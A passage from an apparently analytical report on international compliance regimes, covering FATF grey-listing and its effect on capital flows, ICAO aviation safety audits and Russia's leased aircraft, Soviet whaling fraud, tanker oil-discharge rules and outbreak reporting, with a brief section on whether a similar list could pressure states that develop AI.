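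Her result fits the theory, but listing does more than frighten investors. A listed country also receives a detailed plan, deadlines and regular questions from other governments. Some of the legal change may come from that attention, and its effect is hard to separate from that of lost business.

### How much money leaves

The largest well-known estimate of lost business comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), a paper by two economists at the International Monetary Fund. It uses quarterly figures for 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Capital inflows fell sharply around the time of listing, but a listed country may have other troubles that would drive investors away anyway. Kida and Paetzold therefore controlled for many factors, including interest rates, credit ratings, exchange rates, oil prices and growth. Variants and combinations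 of these brought the total to 2,842 candidate variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

They used double-selection lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes each variable it uses, so variables that explain little drop out. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and once to find what predicts listing, then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on listing and every variable that survived either round. Without the second round, a factor that strongly predicts listing but only modestly predicts inflows could drop out, and its effect would be mistaken for an effect of listing.

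They estimated that listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

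That interval understates the uncertainty. The 7.6 per cent is an average over the period from three quarters before listing to three quarters after. Narrowing the window to one quarter on either side lowered the estimate to 4.8 per cent, and widening it to four raised it to 8.2 per cent. Only about 0.7 per cent of observations involved a listing, although the result held in a rebalanced sample. The domestic controls are also lagged by a year, so if a political crisis broke out in the same months as the listing, the estimate could include damage caused by the crisis.

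Lagarda and Verastegui applied similar methods to later data from 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found much smaller effects. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the $100 billion economy. They also compared each country just before and just after FATF published its decision, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. To check that nothing else about FATF's calendar caused the drop, they moved the listing dates at random to other FATF meetings 500 times, and the drop disappeared. The fall in inflows was largest in emerging economies and in countries open to trade and foreign capital. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

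Other researchers found smaller effects or none, and Kida and Paetzold review several of their studies. One study of payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Another, of 38 tax havens, found little systematic effect. A third, by Balakina and colleagues, covered 126 countries and found no consistent effect on bank flows. By contrast, Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 per cent, but the estimate is based on only ten listed countries.

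Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, describe the evidence that blacklisting drives investors away as mixed at best. Their later work showed that the estimates depend on which countries a researcher includes and what counts as a listing. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared each blacklisted country with a weighted mix of similar countries and found that listing lowered GDP per head in only a third of the cases. News of a big laundering scandal did no measurable harm to the national economy, so being listed probably harmed countries more than the laundering itself did.

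It seems most likely that listing does moderate damage on average, mostly in open emerging economies, and that the 7.6 per cent figure is near the top of the plausible range. Governments may still reform when the true loss is small, because M, the loss of markets in the condition for cheating set out earlier, is the loss they expect. A finance minister who has read the largest estimate may expect a large loss.

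### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024. On 19 June 2026 it judged that the country had substantially completed its action plan, and a team then went to check. The plenary removed the country on 30 October, just over two years after listing it. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government tightened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns companies, cooperated more with foreign investigators and brought more cases for money laundering and terrorist financing. The police also made more use of intelligence from banks.

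Some of Côte d'Ivoire's reforms must have changed what officials do, because prosecutions need investigators, files and judges as well as a new law, and FATF's team visited to check whether the reforms were in operation. But the numbers of investigations and prosecutions measure only official activity, and a government that knows which figures its examiners want can produce them for two years. None of the published evidence shows that less dirty money now passes through Abidjan. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial but expensive compliance. Côte d'Ivoire's next full evaluation would be a fair test, because the country will have been free of the list's pressure for some years.

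Many listed countries also break the rules more because they lack capacity than because they choose to. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 per cent of the effectiveness outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had the lowest rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that the October plenary agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that those countries can tackle the most useful reforms first.

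### Countries that the lists do not move

Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years. FATF asks all countries to keep out Iranian and North Korean banks, forbid new correspondent accounts (which banks use to make cross-border payments for one another) and review existing ones. Iran has left most of its 2016 action plan unfinished. It has taken steps to ratify two of the treaties FATF asked for, on organised crime and on terrorist financing, but with reservations that FATF considers too broad, according to HeadTopics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026). So the pressure on Iran has had some effect, though not enough. Both countries were under heavy sanctions anyway, and banks that have already left cannot be used as a further threat. In the terms of the earlier condition, almost all of M is used up, and a further listing adds little to the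 cost of staying in breach.

FATF can still put pressure on countries that have economic ties to lose. Myanmar is on the black list but faces only extra checks, and FATF has warned that it will consider countermeasures if Myanmar makes no further progress, notably against its scam compounds, by February 2027. Vietnam, a large exporter on the grey list, has until the same month to show tangible improvements.

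FATF put Russia on its first public list in 2000, removed it in 2002 after it passed a law against money laundering, and admitted it as a member in 2003. On 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership. Ukraine has since pressed FATF to blacklist Russia, without success. The plenary decides by consensus, so China and India, which trade heavily with Russia, would have to agree. Russia's central bank still posts copies of FATF's lists, including *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Russia has lost its say in FATF, but FATF has not asked the world's banks to avoid it, and much of the pressure on Russian finance comes from Western sanctions instead.

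The United States is at the centre of the system, but is itself deficient. Its Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who own or control them, to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. In 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the country must still report, but they do not have to name their American owners.

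In June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the retreat might perpetuate the risk of illicit finance (Jarvis 2026, *GAO Flags Risks After Corporate Transparency Act Rollback*). The same month the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rated the United States only partially compliant on ownership information (Pinner 2026, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*). FATF's assessors had visited in March, a year after the first exemption, so the prospect of their visit had not prevented that exemption.

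FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. The country scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and fully or mostly met 30 of the 40 recommendations, ABC Color reported. But FATF gave its lowest rating for ownership transparency, Pycraft (2026) noted in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. Applicants filed to form more than five million companies in the United States in 2025, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*. FATF also criticised gaps in the rules for lawyers, accountants and estate agents. It placed the country in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to fix the main problems.

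This is not simply favouritism, because the grey list is for countries whose systems are weak overall, and a country with nine good marks out of eleven would probably have stayed off it whatever its size. The assessors also publicly criticised a powerful member. But Côte d'Ivoire had to make information about company ownership more accessible while it was on the list, whereas the United States restricted such information with no visible harm in the markets. It is also unclear what FATF could do if the three years passed without change. It could in theory grey-list the United States, but few banks could stop dealing in dollars, and much of their fear of dirty money is already a fear of American prosecutors.

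### Would a list move a leading AI state?

Several proposals for governing AI borrow from FATF, and its record suggests which countries a similar list would influence. The countries that reformed to get off the grey list needed foreign banks and investors more than those banks and investors needed them. A country that wants to host data centres but has to import its chips is in a similar position, and a bad public rating could make it lose both chips and investors. The United States is less exposed because its companies design most of the advanced chips and run much of the world's cloud computing, so customers who left would have few places to go. China depends more on others, but Washington has already restricted its access to chips, so a list would add little pressure unless it also offered China a way to get those restrictions lifted.

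A credible assessor is easier to imagine. FATF's assessors gave the United States its lowest mark without reading every bank's books, because they were judging laws, supervision and results. Assessors could judge a government's oversight of AI companies in much the same way, without seeing the most valuable secrets. But they would have to be recruited, and much of the expertise is in the companies and in the two governments with the most to hide from each other. FATF can also look at court cases and company registers that are already public, whereas a secret training run leaves no comparable public record.

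Private enforcement looks weakest for AI. Thousands of banks react to FATF's lists, and each can drop a small country at little cost to itself and fears a fine if it does not. For AI, the private actors would be chip suppliers, cloud companies, insurers and investors. The most important are few, and many are based in the states that a list would need to discipline. Most would have no reason to stop dealing with a listed country unless their own governments punished them for it, as American prosecutors punished TD Bank.

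## How aviation safety audits are tied to market access

FATF publishes a judgement and leaves banks to act on it. In civil aviation, governments act themselves, because each one decides which foreign airlines may land at its airports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its own aviation. It cannot ground an airline or close a route, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Commission and other regulators do so based on ICAO's standards.

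The system is based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which covers civil aircraft but not state aircraft, such as military planes. Under the Convention, the state that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly. A Korean passenger on a Thai-registered plane depends on inspectors whom Korea does not employ or supervise, so Korea has good reason to ask how well they work.

### What ICAO's auditors examine

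ICAO began its audits in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. By January 2025 it had audited 187 states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic, according to ICAO. The auditors assess governments and do not inspect airlines. One proposal for AI would copy this approach.

1. The state answers a questionnaire and uploads documents to an online system. ICAO uses them to set the length of the visit and the size of the team. It chooses which states to visit partly by risk, looking at past results, the amount of air traffic and progress on earlier problems.
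2. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight areas: aviation law, the regulator's organisation, staff licensing, flight operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air traffic services and airports.
3. They mark each applicable question satisfactory or not satisfactory. If the state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, they record a deficiency, so the burden of proof is on the state.
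4. ICAO divides the satisfactory answers by the number of applicable questions. A state that satisfies 490 out of 700, for example, scores 70 per cent. ICAO publishes the scores on its website.
5. The state corrects the faults and ICAO checks the corrections. Documents are enough to show that a state has passed a law, but ICAO visits again to see whether inspectors are doing their work.

Between audits, ICAO can send a state a mandatory information request. An incomplete or late answer can itself count as a deficiency.

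The most serious result of an audit is a Significant Safety Concern. ICAO raises one when a state lets an airline or other operator that falls below minimum standards keep its approval, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO sends the technical details to that state and all other members, which can then decide whether to restrict the state's airlines.

Many low scores seem to reflect a lack of capacity. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* for 2022 to 2024, 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays better. About 35 per cent have no effective way of funding those authorities adequately. ICAO suggests that such states delegate some of their oversight work to a regional body or another state,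 although they remain responsible for the result.

The average score of 159 states rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. Scores for laws, institutions, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, but those for licensing, surveillance and fixing known faults rose by only about 3.7. FATF's two sets of marks show the same gap. Progress was also uneven between countries. Where ICAO could compare two audits, 50 scores rose, by about 21 points on average, and 39 fell, by about 15. ICAO takes these results as a sign that its audits help, and they may, but the 39 declines suggest that some states let oversight slip once the auditors have left.

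### Who decides which airlines may land

The FAA rates countries rather than individual airlines. According to its *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its regulator oversees its airlines to ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot add flights to the United States or enter code-shares, in which an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own name.

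The European Union has kept a list of the airlines it bans since 2006. If the EU distrusts a country's regulator, it bans every airline the regulator has certified. In June 2026 the list had 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. A banned airline may still serve Europe if it hires aircraft and their crews from an approved airline.

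The list also affects passengers, though less directly. WAM's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports an EU survey in which only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 per cent check the list before flying, so most of its effect probably comes from the landing ban itself.

A ban can last for many years, as when the EU barred all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines from 2006 until June 2026. As part of its effort to end that ban, the Kyrgyz regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026).

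### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

In 2015, the FAA downgraded Thailand from the Category 1 safety rating it had held since 1997 (CAPA, *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA*, 2025). The Thai regulator had too few technical officers and had problems with certification for transporting hazardous goods (Shepardson, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, 2025). The downgrade barred Thai airlines from starting or expanding flights to the United States, either in their own planes or through code-shares. It also affected other routes, because countries such as South Korea align their own rules with the FAA rating (The Pattaya News, *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA*, 2025).

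The downgrade's cost to Thai airlines is hard to estimate because it consisted largely of flights they never launched. When the FAA restored the rating, no airline was flying between Thailand and the United States, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025). The downgrade does not fully explain this, because American airlines had stopped serving Thailand before 2015 and the rating did not restrict them. United Airlines resumed flights to Bangkok in October 2025, the first American carrier to return in more than 11 years, according to the Thai regulator, CAAT (2025).

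Thailand resolved a Significant Safety Concern from ICAO in 2017 but did not regain its FAA Category 1 rating for another eight years. It may have put ICAO's warning first because that warning went to every government, including those whose airports Thai airlines used most. The FAA began a full reassessment only in November 2024. It made 36 findings, which Thailand resolved by revising its regulations and working with the industry, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The two sides settled the last points in March 2025, and the FAA restored the rating on 22 April.

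Mexico regained its top rating faster, with help from the United States. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after more than two years of joint work in which it repeatedly sent teams of safety experts, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). American airlines also stood to gain, because the downgrade had stopped them from selling seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights. The FAA thus combined a trade measure with assistance, as the Montreal Protocol does. The FAA's Category 2 list, reproduced in Airways (2022), had ten entries in April 2022. Three of them, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, were back in Category 1 by the end of April 2025.

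### Do better audits mean fewer crashes?

ICAO's own evidence that audits reduce accidents is suggestive at best. ICAO took the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, used it to project fatal accidents as traffic grew, and compared the projection with the actual number. Actual accidents fell while the projection rose. But the comparison assumes that without the audits flying would have become no safer after 1999, even though aircraft and other technology kept improving. ICAO itself credits several causes, and it does not estimate how much a higher audit score lowers a country's accident rate.

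Such an estimate would be difficult to make because accidents are rare. Airlines in ICAO's member states have about two accidents per million departures, according to figures Russia cited in a 2025 paper. At that rate, a country with 50,000 departures a year would average one accident every ten years, so a decade without one could reflect good oversight or luck. Researchers could compare groups of countries with high and low scores, but they would have to separate the effects of aircraft and oversight, because richer countries tend to have newer aircraft as well as better-paid inspectors. Regulators act on audit scores without this proof because they can see how bad oversight leads to accidents, for example when an inspector never visits an airline and so misses its faulty repairs.

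### Why most states want to comply

In the earlier condition for cheating, g is small for aviation. A government that neglects oversight saves some inspectors' wages but puts its own citizens at risk, and it gains no advantage over its rivals by letting its airlines fly badly maintained planes. A government racing to build the most capable AI might think it would gain an advantage by letting its developers skip safety tests.

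Detection is also fairly easy, because international flights land at airports where foreign inspectors can examine the plane and its papers, and ICAO can ask for the records behind them. M, the loss of markets, falls on airlines that need foreign routes, so they have a strong reason to press their government for reform. The state that imposes the restriction usually loses little, since going without a small country's flights is a minor inconvenience and the restricting state's own airlines may pick up the passengers.

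These incentives are weaker where airlines fly few routes to the countries that restrict them, which may be one reason Kyrgyzstan took twenty years. They were weakest for Russia after 2022.

### Russia and the leased planes

In February 2022 Russian airlines were flying 515 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The owners had registered most of them in Bermuda and Ireland. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU, the United States and others closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and the EU banned the supply, maintenance and insurance of aircraft for Russia. The leasing companies demanded their planes back, and Bermuda and Ireland suspended the certificates that declared them fit to fly.

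On 19 March Russia adopted Decree 411, which let its airlines register the planes in Russia without proof that they had been removed from the foreign register. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that Russia "would remain without aviation" if it returned them, according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). The Chicago Convention forbids registration in two states at once, because a plane's safety certificates depend on knowing which state is responsible for it.

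ICAO responded in stages over six months:

- On 18 March it reminded all states of their duty to watch foreign operators and shared information about planes that might be flying with suspended certificates.
- On 28 March it sent Russia a mandatory information request, asking how Russia made sure that planes had left one register before they joined another.
- On 15 June, having received no such evidence, it issued a Significant Safety Concern and told all member states.
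- On 22 June its governing Council decided by majority that Russia had infringed the Convention, and it referred the case to the Assembly of all members.
- In September, when a 90-day deadline had passed, it placed a red flag against Russia on its public website, as The Insider's *ICAO red-flags Russia over flight safety* reported.

By late April the FAA had Russia in Category 2 and the EU had banned 21 Russian airlines. The EU insisted that its ban was a safety measure and not another sanction, according to Aviación al Día's *EU adds 21 Russian airlines to its blacklist* (2022). These measures added little, since the airlines could already no longer fly to Europe or the United States. As with Iran on FATF's black list, the other side had already used up most of M. Russia also had far more to gain from not complying than a state that underpays its inspectors, because complying would have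 meant losing much of its fleet.

Planes with suspended certificates kept flying abroad. ICAO's evidence includes flights to or from Egypt, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan between March and June 2022. But double registration made a plane ineligible for international flights, which gave Russian airlines a reason to settle with the owners and remove the planes from the foreign register. By January 2025 they had removed 365 planes from Bermuda's register, according to Meduza's *Russian airlines resolve dual registration issue for over 300 aircraft* (2025). According to www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025* (2026), they removed 43 more during 2025, and the Aeroflot group had cleared 303 of its 349 aircraft. Aeroflot said it paid with its own and borrowed money.

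This is real compliance, one plane at a time, but ICAO's flag was only part of the cause. Some planes had been seized abroad early in the war, and an airline that flew a plane to a foreign airport before settling with its owner risked losing it. The owners' property rights and the registration rule both encouraged compliance, and both worked only because Russian airlines still had routes to lose in countries that had not closed their airspace to them.

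Russia has tried to have the flag removed, calling the decision political in a July 2025 paper to the ICAO Assembly, *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)*. It objected that ICAO had raised the concern without a new visit, and noted that it had scored 80.69 per cent in its last full audit, in 2014–2015. The objection about the visit is weak, because the double registration was public and the minister had explained its purpose to parliament. Russia had a stronger complaint that the flag covers airworthiness in general, even though thousands of its aircraft have only ever had one registration. It had also lost its seat on ICAO's Council in 2022 and failed to win it back, as AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reported. Russia evidently minded the embarrassment, but this did not persuade it to return the planes.

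By late 2026, Russian airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of the 407 planes that stayed in the country, and the transport ministry was proposing to let them keep flying the rest until the end of 2028 (Meduza, *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned*, 2026). Insurers have borne part of the cost. After London's High Court ruled in June 2025 that war-risk policies covered the losses, leasing companies received more than $1 billion for 147 planes (Estado de Minas, *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados*, 2026).

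Sanctions on spare parts have hurt Russian aviation more than the flag has. Nearly a fifth of the largest airlines' planes stood idle in October 2026, twice the normal share, and Moscow had asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Russia could not easily replace the planes itself, as it had built only seven of the 108 airliners planned by January 2025. Its aviation inspectorate grounded more than 480 aircraft between 2023 and 2025 until airlines fixed their faults, and the inspectorate's head complained of falsified maintenance, according to MTV Uutiset's *Kyllä, me väärensimme* (2026). Russian passengers now bear much of the risk that the audits are meant to reduce, mostly on domestic flights, which no foreign regulator can stop.

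## Whaling records and outbreak alerts when the truth is costly

Governments have depended largely on self-reporting to monitor whaling, tanker discharges and disease outbreaks, although an honest report could do the reporter serious harm. Foreign inspectors can examine an aircraft when it lands, but they could not watch whaling fleets that spent months in the Antarctic or tankers that washed out their tanks at night in mid-ocean, and a new disease usually appears first in a local hospital. A whaling state that admitted its illegal catch would have had to give up that catch, and a country that announces an outbreak may lose its tourists within days.

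### What Soviet whalers reported and what they killed

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set rules under it. At various times the IWC capped the total catch, closed seasons and waters, protected the rarest species and set minimum lengths for others. Members had to report the species, sex, length and location of each whale they killed. Until 1972 nobody could verify these reports, according to *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese whaling data.

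The Soviet Union signed the convention and began to break it in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true catch from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists who had sailed with the fleets. They estimate that the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales and left nearly 180,000 of them out of its official figures. The Antarctic fleets accounted for most of the unreported catch.

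| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Soviet fleets lied most about the species with the strictest rules. The IWC had cut the Antarctic humpback season to three days in 1952, yet two Soviet fleets killed 25,000 humpbacks there between 1959 and 1961. They reported more fin whales than they caught, possibly to account for oil that came from other species. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed 681 right whales, which were illegal to hunt commercially, and reported 11. A later estimate put the eastern North Pacific right whale population at about 30.

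The false figures also led the IWC to make a bad rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and recorded many of them as males. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so the IWC lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch the smaller females, which were in fact the more depleted sex.

Soviet crews cheated because of how Moscow paid them. Planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of salary. The next year's target often started from the level they had just reached. In 1966 the state inspectors aboard one fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales it caught were illegal, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later it received two telegrams at once,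 one with a complaint about illegal whales and the other with an extra 12,000 tons for the plan. The captains tried to avoid illegal whales and caught nothing for three days. Officials in Moscow then told the inspectors to help meet the plan.

These inspectors wrote candid reports for their own ministry, while the delegation to the IWC presented false ones. A government needs fairly accurate records to run a large programme, even when it lies about the programme to everyone else, and those records eventually exposed the whaling.

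### Why suspicion never became proof

Other whaling countries had plenty of reasons to suspect the Soviet Union. Humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand became so scarce in the early 1960s that the whaling stations there closed. In the same years, three scientists assessed the Antarctic stocks for the IWC. Other countries' figures showed whalers catching fewer and smaller whales for the same effort, as expected when a population is shrinking. The Soviet figures followed no pattern, and the scientists ignored most of them. A Soviet captain, Alexey Solyanik, privately advised one of the three, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time on the Soviet figures.

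There was physical evidence as well. Biologists used to fire numbered tags into whales and ask whalers to return them. Soviet fleets returned two tags from humpbacks but reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. The number of Soviet fleets was also hard to explain. The Soviet Union had agreed to take 20 per cent of the Antarctic catch, which two fleets could have managed, but it was running four. In the 1962–63 season it took almost 34 per cent.

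By 1960, Norwegian whalers had concluded that Soviet delegates voted against longer seasons and higher catches because the limits held back only the Soviet Union's competitors. None of them said this at the IWC. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, this was because the convention had a procedure for members to report their own violations but not each other's, and because the Norwegians feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out and leave no agreement at all.

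A third reason was that the Soviet Union was not the only country cheating. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) tested Japan's records against the true Soviet ones. Before 1972, one Soviet fleet in the Southern Hemisphere killed 5,536 female sperm whales, of which only 153 reached the legal length. Japanese fleets killed 5,799 and reported that 5,686 reached it. The Japanese would have had to be 37 times better at finding large females, so they almost certainly falsified the lengths. Japan therefore had little interest in a procedure for examining other countries' records.

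### Observers arrive after the whales have gone

Norway proposed in 1954 that foreign observers should sail on whaling ships. In a secret 1961 report, Soviet officials calculated that 60 per cent of the whales their fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and that humpbacks would disappear from the catch if observers came aboard.

The Soviet delegation usually delayed the plan for observers rather than opposing it outright. It declined to discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were temporarily outside the convention. When they returned, it wanted all five whaling countries to ratify their quota agreement first. It asked for observers from communist countries only, and later for a new division of the quotas. Japan often helped with the delay. Observers finally boarded the ships in 1972, when the most valuable species were already scarce.

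Large-scale illegal whaling then stopped, although the shortage of whales must have played some part. Smaller-scale cheating continued. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Catcher boats radioed ahead when they had an illegal whale, and the factory ship's crew distracted the observer for the half hour they needed to cut it up. One observer could not stay on deck day and night. The way observers were assigned was a worse flaw. Japan and the Soviet Union supplied the observers for each other's fleets while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, and some Japanese observers knew about the illegal catches and went along with them.

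The fraud came to light only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) recounts how some Soviet biologists had kept the secret catch data. Their colleague Alexey Yablokov revealed the fraud to 1,500 marine mammal scientists, in what the introduction to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* calls a national confession. Soviet whaling had ended in 1987, so nobody was left to punish, and the IWC had never had the power to impose penalties.

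### Why tanker owners obeyed the more expensive rule

The regime for oil pollution from tankers, which Downs and colleagues used as an example of enforcement, shows how far changing the rule can replace honest reporting. Their account draws on Mitchell's *Regime design matters* (1994, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's 2007 *International Law and International Relations*), which compares two sets of rules that applied to the same ships at the same time.

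After delivering its oil, a tanker used to fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater for stability and rinse the others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or some 400 tons on an average ship, still clung to the tank walls, and the crew pumped it overboard with the dirty water. One set of rules limited how much oil a captain could discharge per mile and capped the total for a voyage at one fifteen-thousandth of the ship's cargo capacity. Captains had to write their discharges in a record book and show it to port inspectors, so the rules asked any captain who broke the limits to incriminate himself.

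The other set of rules required equipment. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either tanks used only for ballast water or machinery that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

| Rule | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Total discharge limit | Oil company surveys, 1972–77 | Oil companies' tankers at about 3 times the limit, independent tankers at about 30 times |
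| Total discharge limit | National Academy of Sciences assumptions, 1981 and 1989 | 50 per cent of tankers in breach, later 15 to 20 per cent |
| Equipment, ships built by 1979 | Register of large tankers, 1991 | 94 per cent complied |
| Equipment, ships built 1980–82 | Same register | 98 per cent complied |
| Equipment, ships built after 1982 | Same register | 98 per cent complied |

The figures on discharges are less reliable than those on equipment, because the company surveys ended a year before the limit took legal effect and the Academy's percentages are expert assumptions. Still, studies of oil slicks and dead seabirds also indicated that many tankers kept dumping oil.

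Judging by costs alone, one would have expected the opposite result. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) reports that separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the waste oil could save $17,000 a voyage. But the saving went to the cargo's owner. Independent shipowners were paid according to how much oil they loaded, so throwing some of it away cost them nothing.

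Mitchell attributes the difference to who could see a breach and who could punish it. Enforcing the discharge limits meant patrolling the ocean for slicks, and a patrol that found one often could not tell which ship had left it. Inspectors could in theory catch offenders in the ports where tankers loaded, because a ship that arrived with perfectly clean tanks must have dumped its waste. But the oil-exporting countries did not want to inspect, since tankers would go to a neighbour's port instead. When a coastal state found a violation on the high seas, it had to pass the evidence to the country where the ship was registered, which lost registration fees if it was strict. From 1983 to 1990, governments fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected, and the average fine had not exceeded $7,000 in any year since 1975.

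The tank rule left far fewer chances to cheat than the discharge limit. A tanker making ten voyages a year for thirty years could break the discharge limit three hundred times, but its owner could break the tank rule only once, when ordering the ship. The shipyard, the insurer and the classification society, a private body that certifies ships as sound, would all know. Without the certificate an owner could not get insurance, and port officials could detain a ship that lacked the equipment. In 1982 fourteen European governments, several of which had voted against the tank requirement, agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that entered their ports. Very few owners took the risk, so hardly any governments ever detained a tanker.

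Honest owners could also see that their competitors had paid for the tanks. With the discharge limits, they had to assume that competitors were saving money by ignoring the rules.

The treaty did not cause all of this compliance. Washing tanks with crude oil recovered enough cargo to pay for itself, and oil companies had begun doing it before they had to. Separate ballast tanks are better evidence of the treaty's effect, because they brought owners no income and almost nobody installed them before the deadline. Mitchell also considers whether owners complied because of American pressure. The United States did force the rule through by threatening to impose its own, but it took less than a fifth of the world's oil imports, and owners could have met a purely American rule by equipping only the ships they sent there.

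The method meant the treaty no longer had to rely on the captain's word, but it was expensive and regulated a proxy for the harm. If every ship had obeyed the discharge limits, that would have prevented almost all the pollution for less money.

### The duty to report an outbreak

Certificates cannot track outbreaks, so disease reporting still begins with what a state is willing to disclose. The 1969 International Health Regulations eventually covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had to rely on official notifications. These were often slow or missing because trading partners reacted badly to them. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in exports and tourism. For years, Ethiopia used the term "acute watery diarrhoea" for outbreaks that foreign experts believed were cholera.

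SARS, a new lung disease, showed how much damage delaying and hiding reports of an outbreak could do. The first known cases appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China informed the WHO only in February 2003, after rumours had spread by email and online. In April a Beijing military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told the press that the city's hospitals were treating far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the authorities removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339. The disease infected about 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

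The WHO acted on unofficial information during the epidemic without clear authority to do so. Its members gave it that authority in new regulations, which they adopted in 2005 and which took effect in 2007. The regulations cover any event that might become an international emergency.

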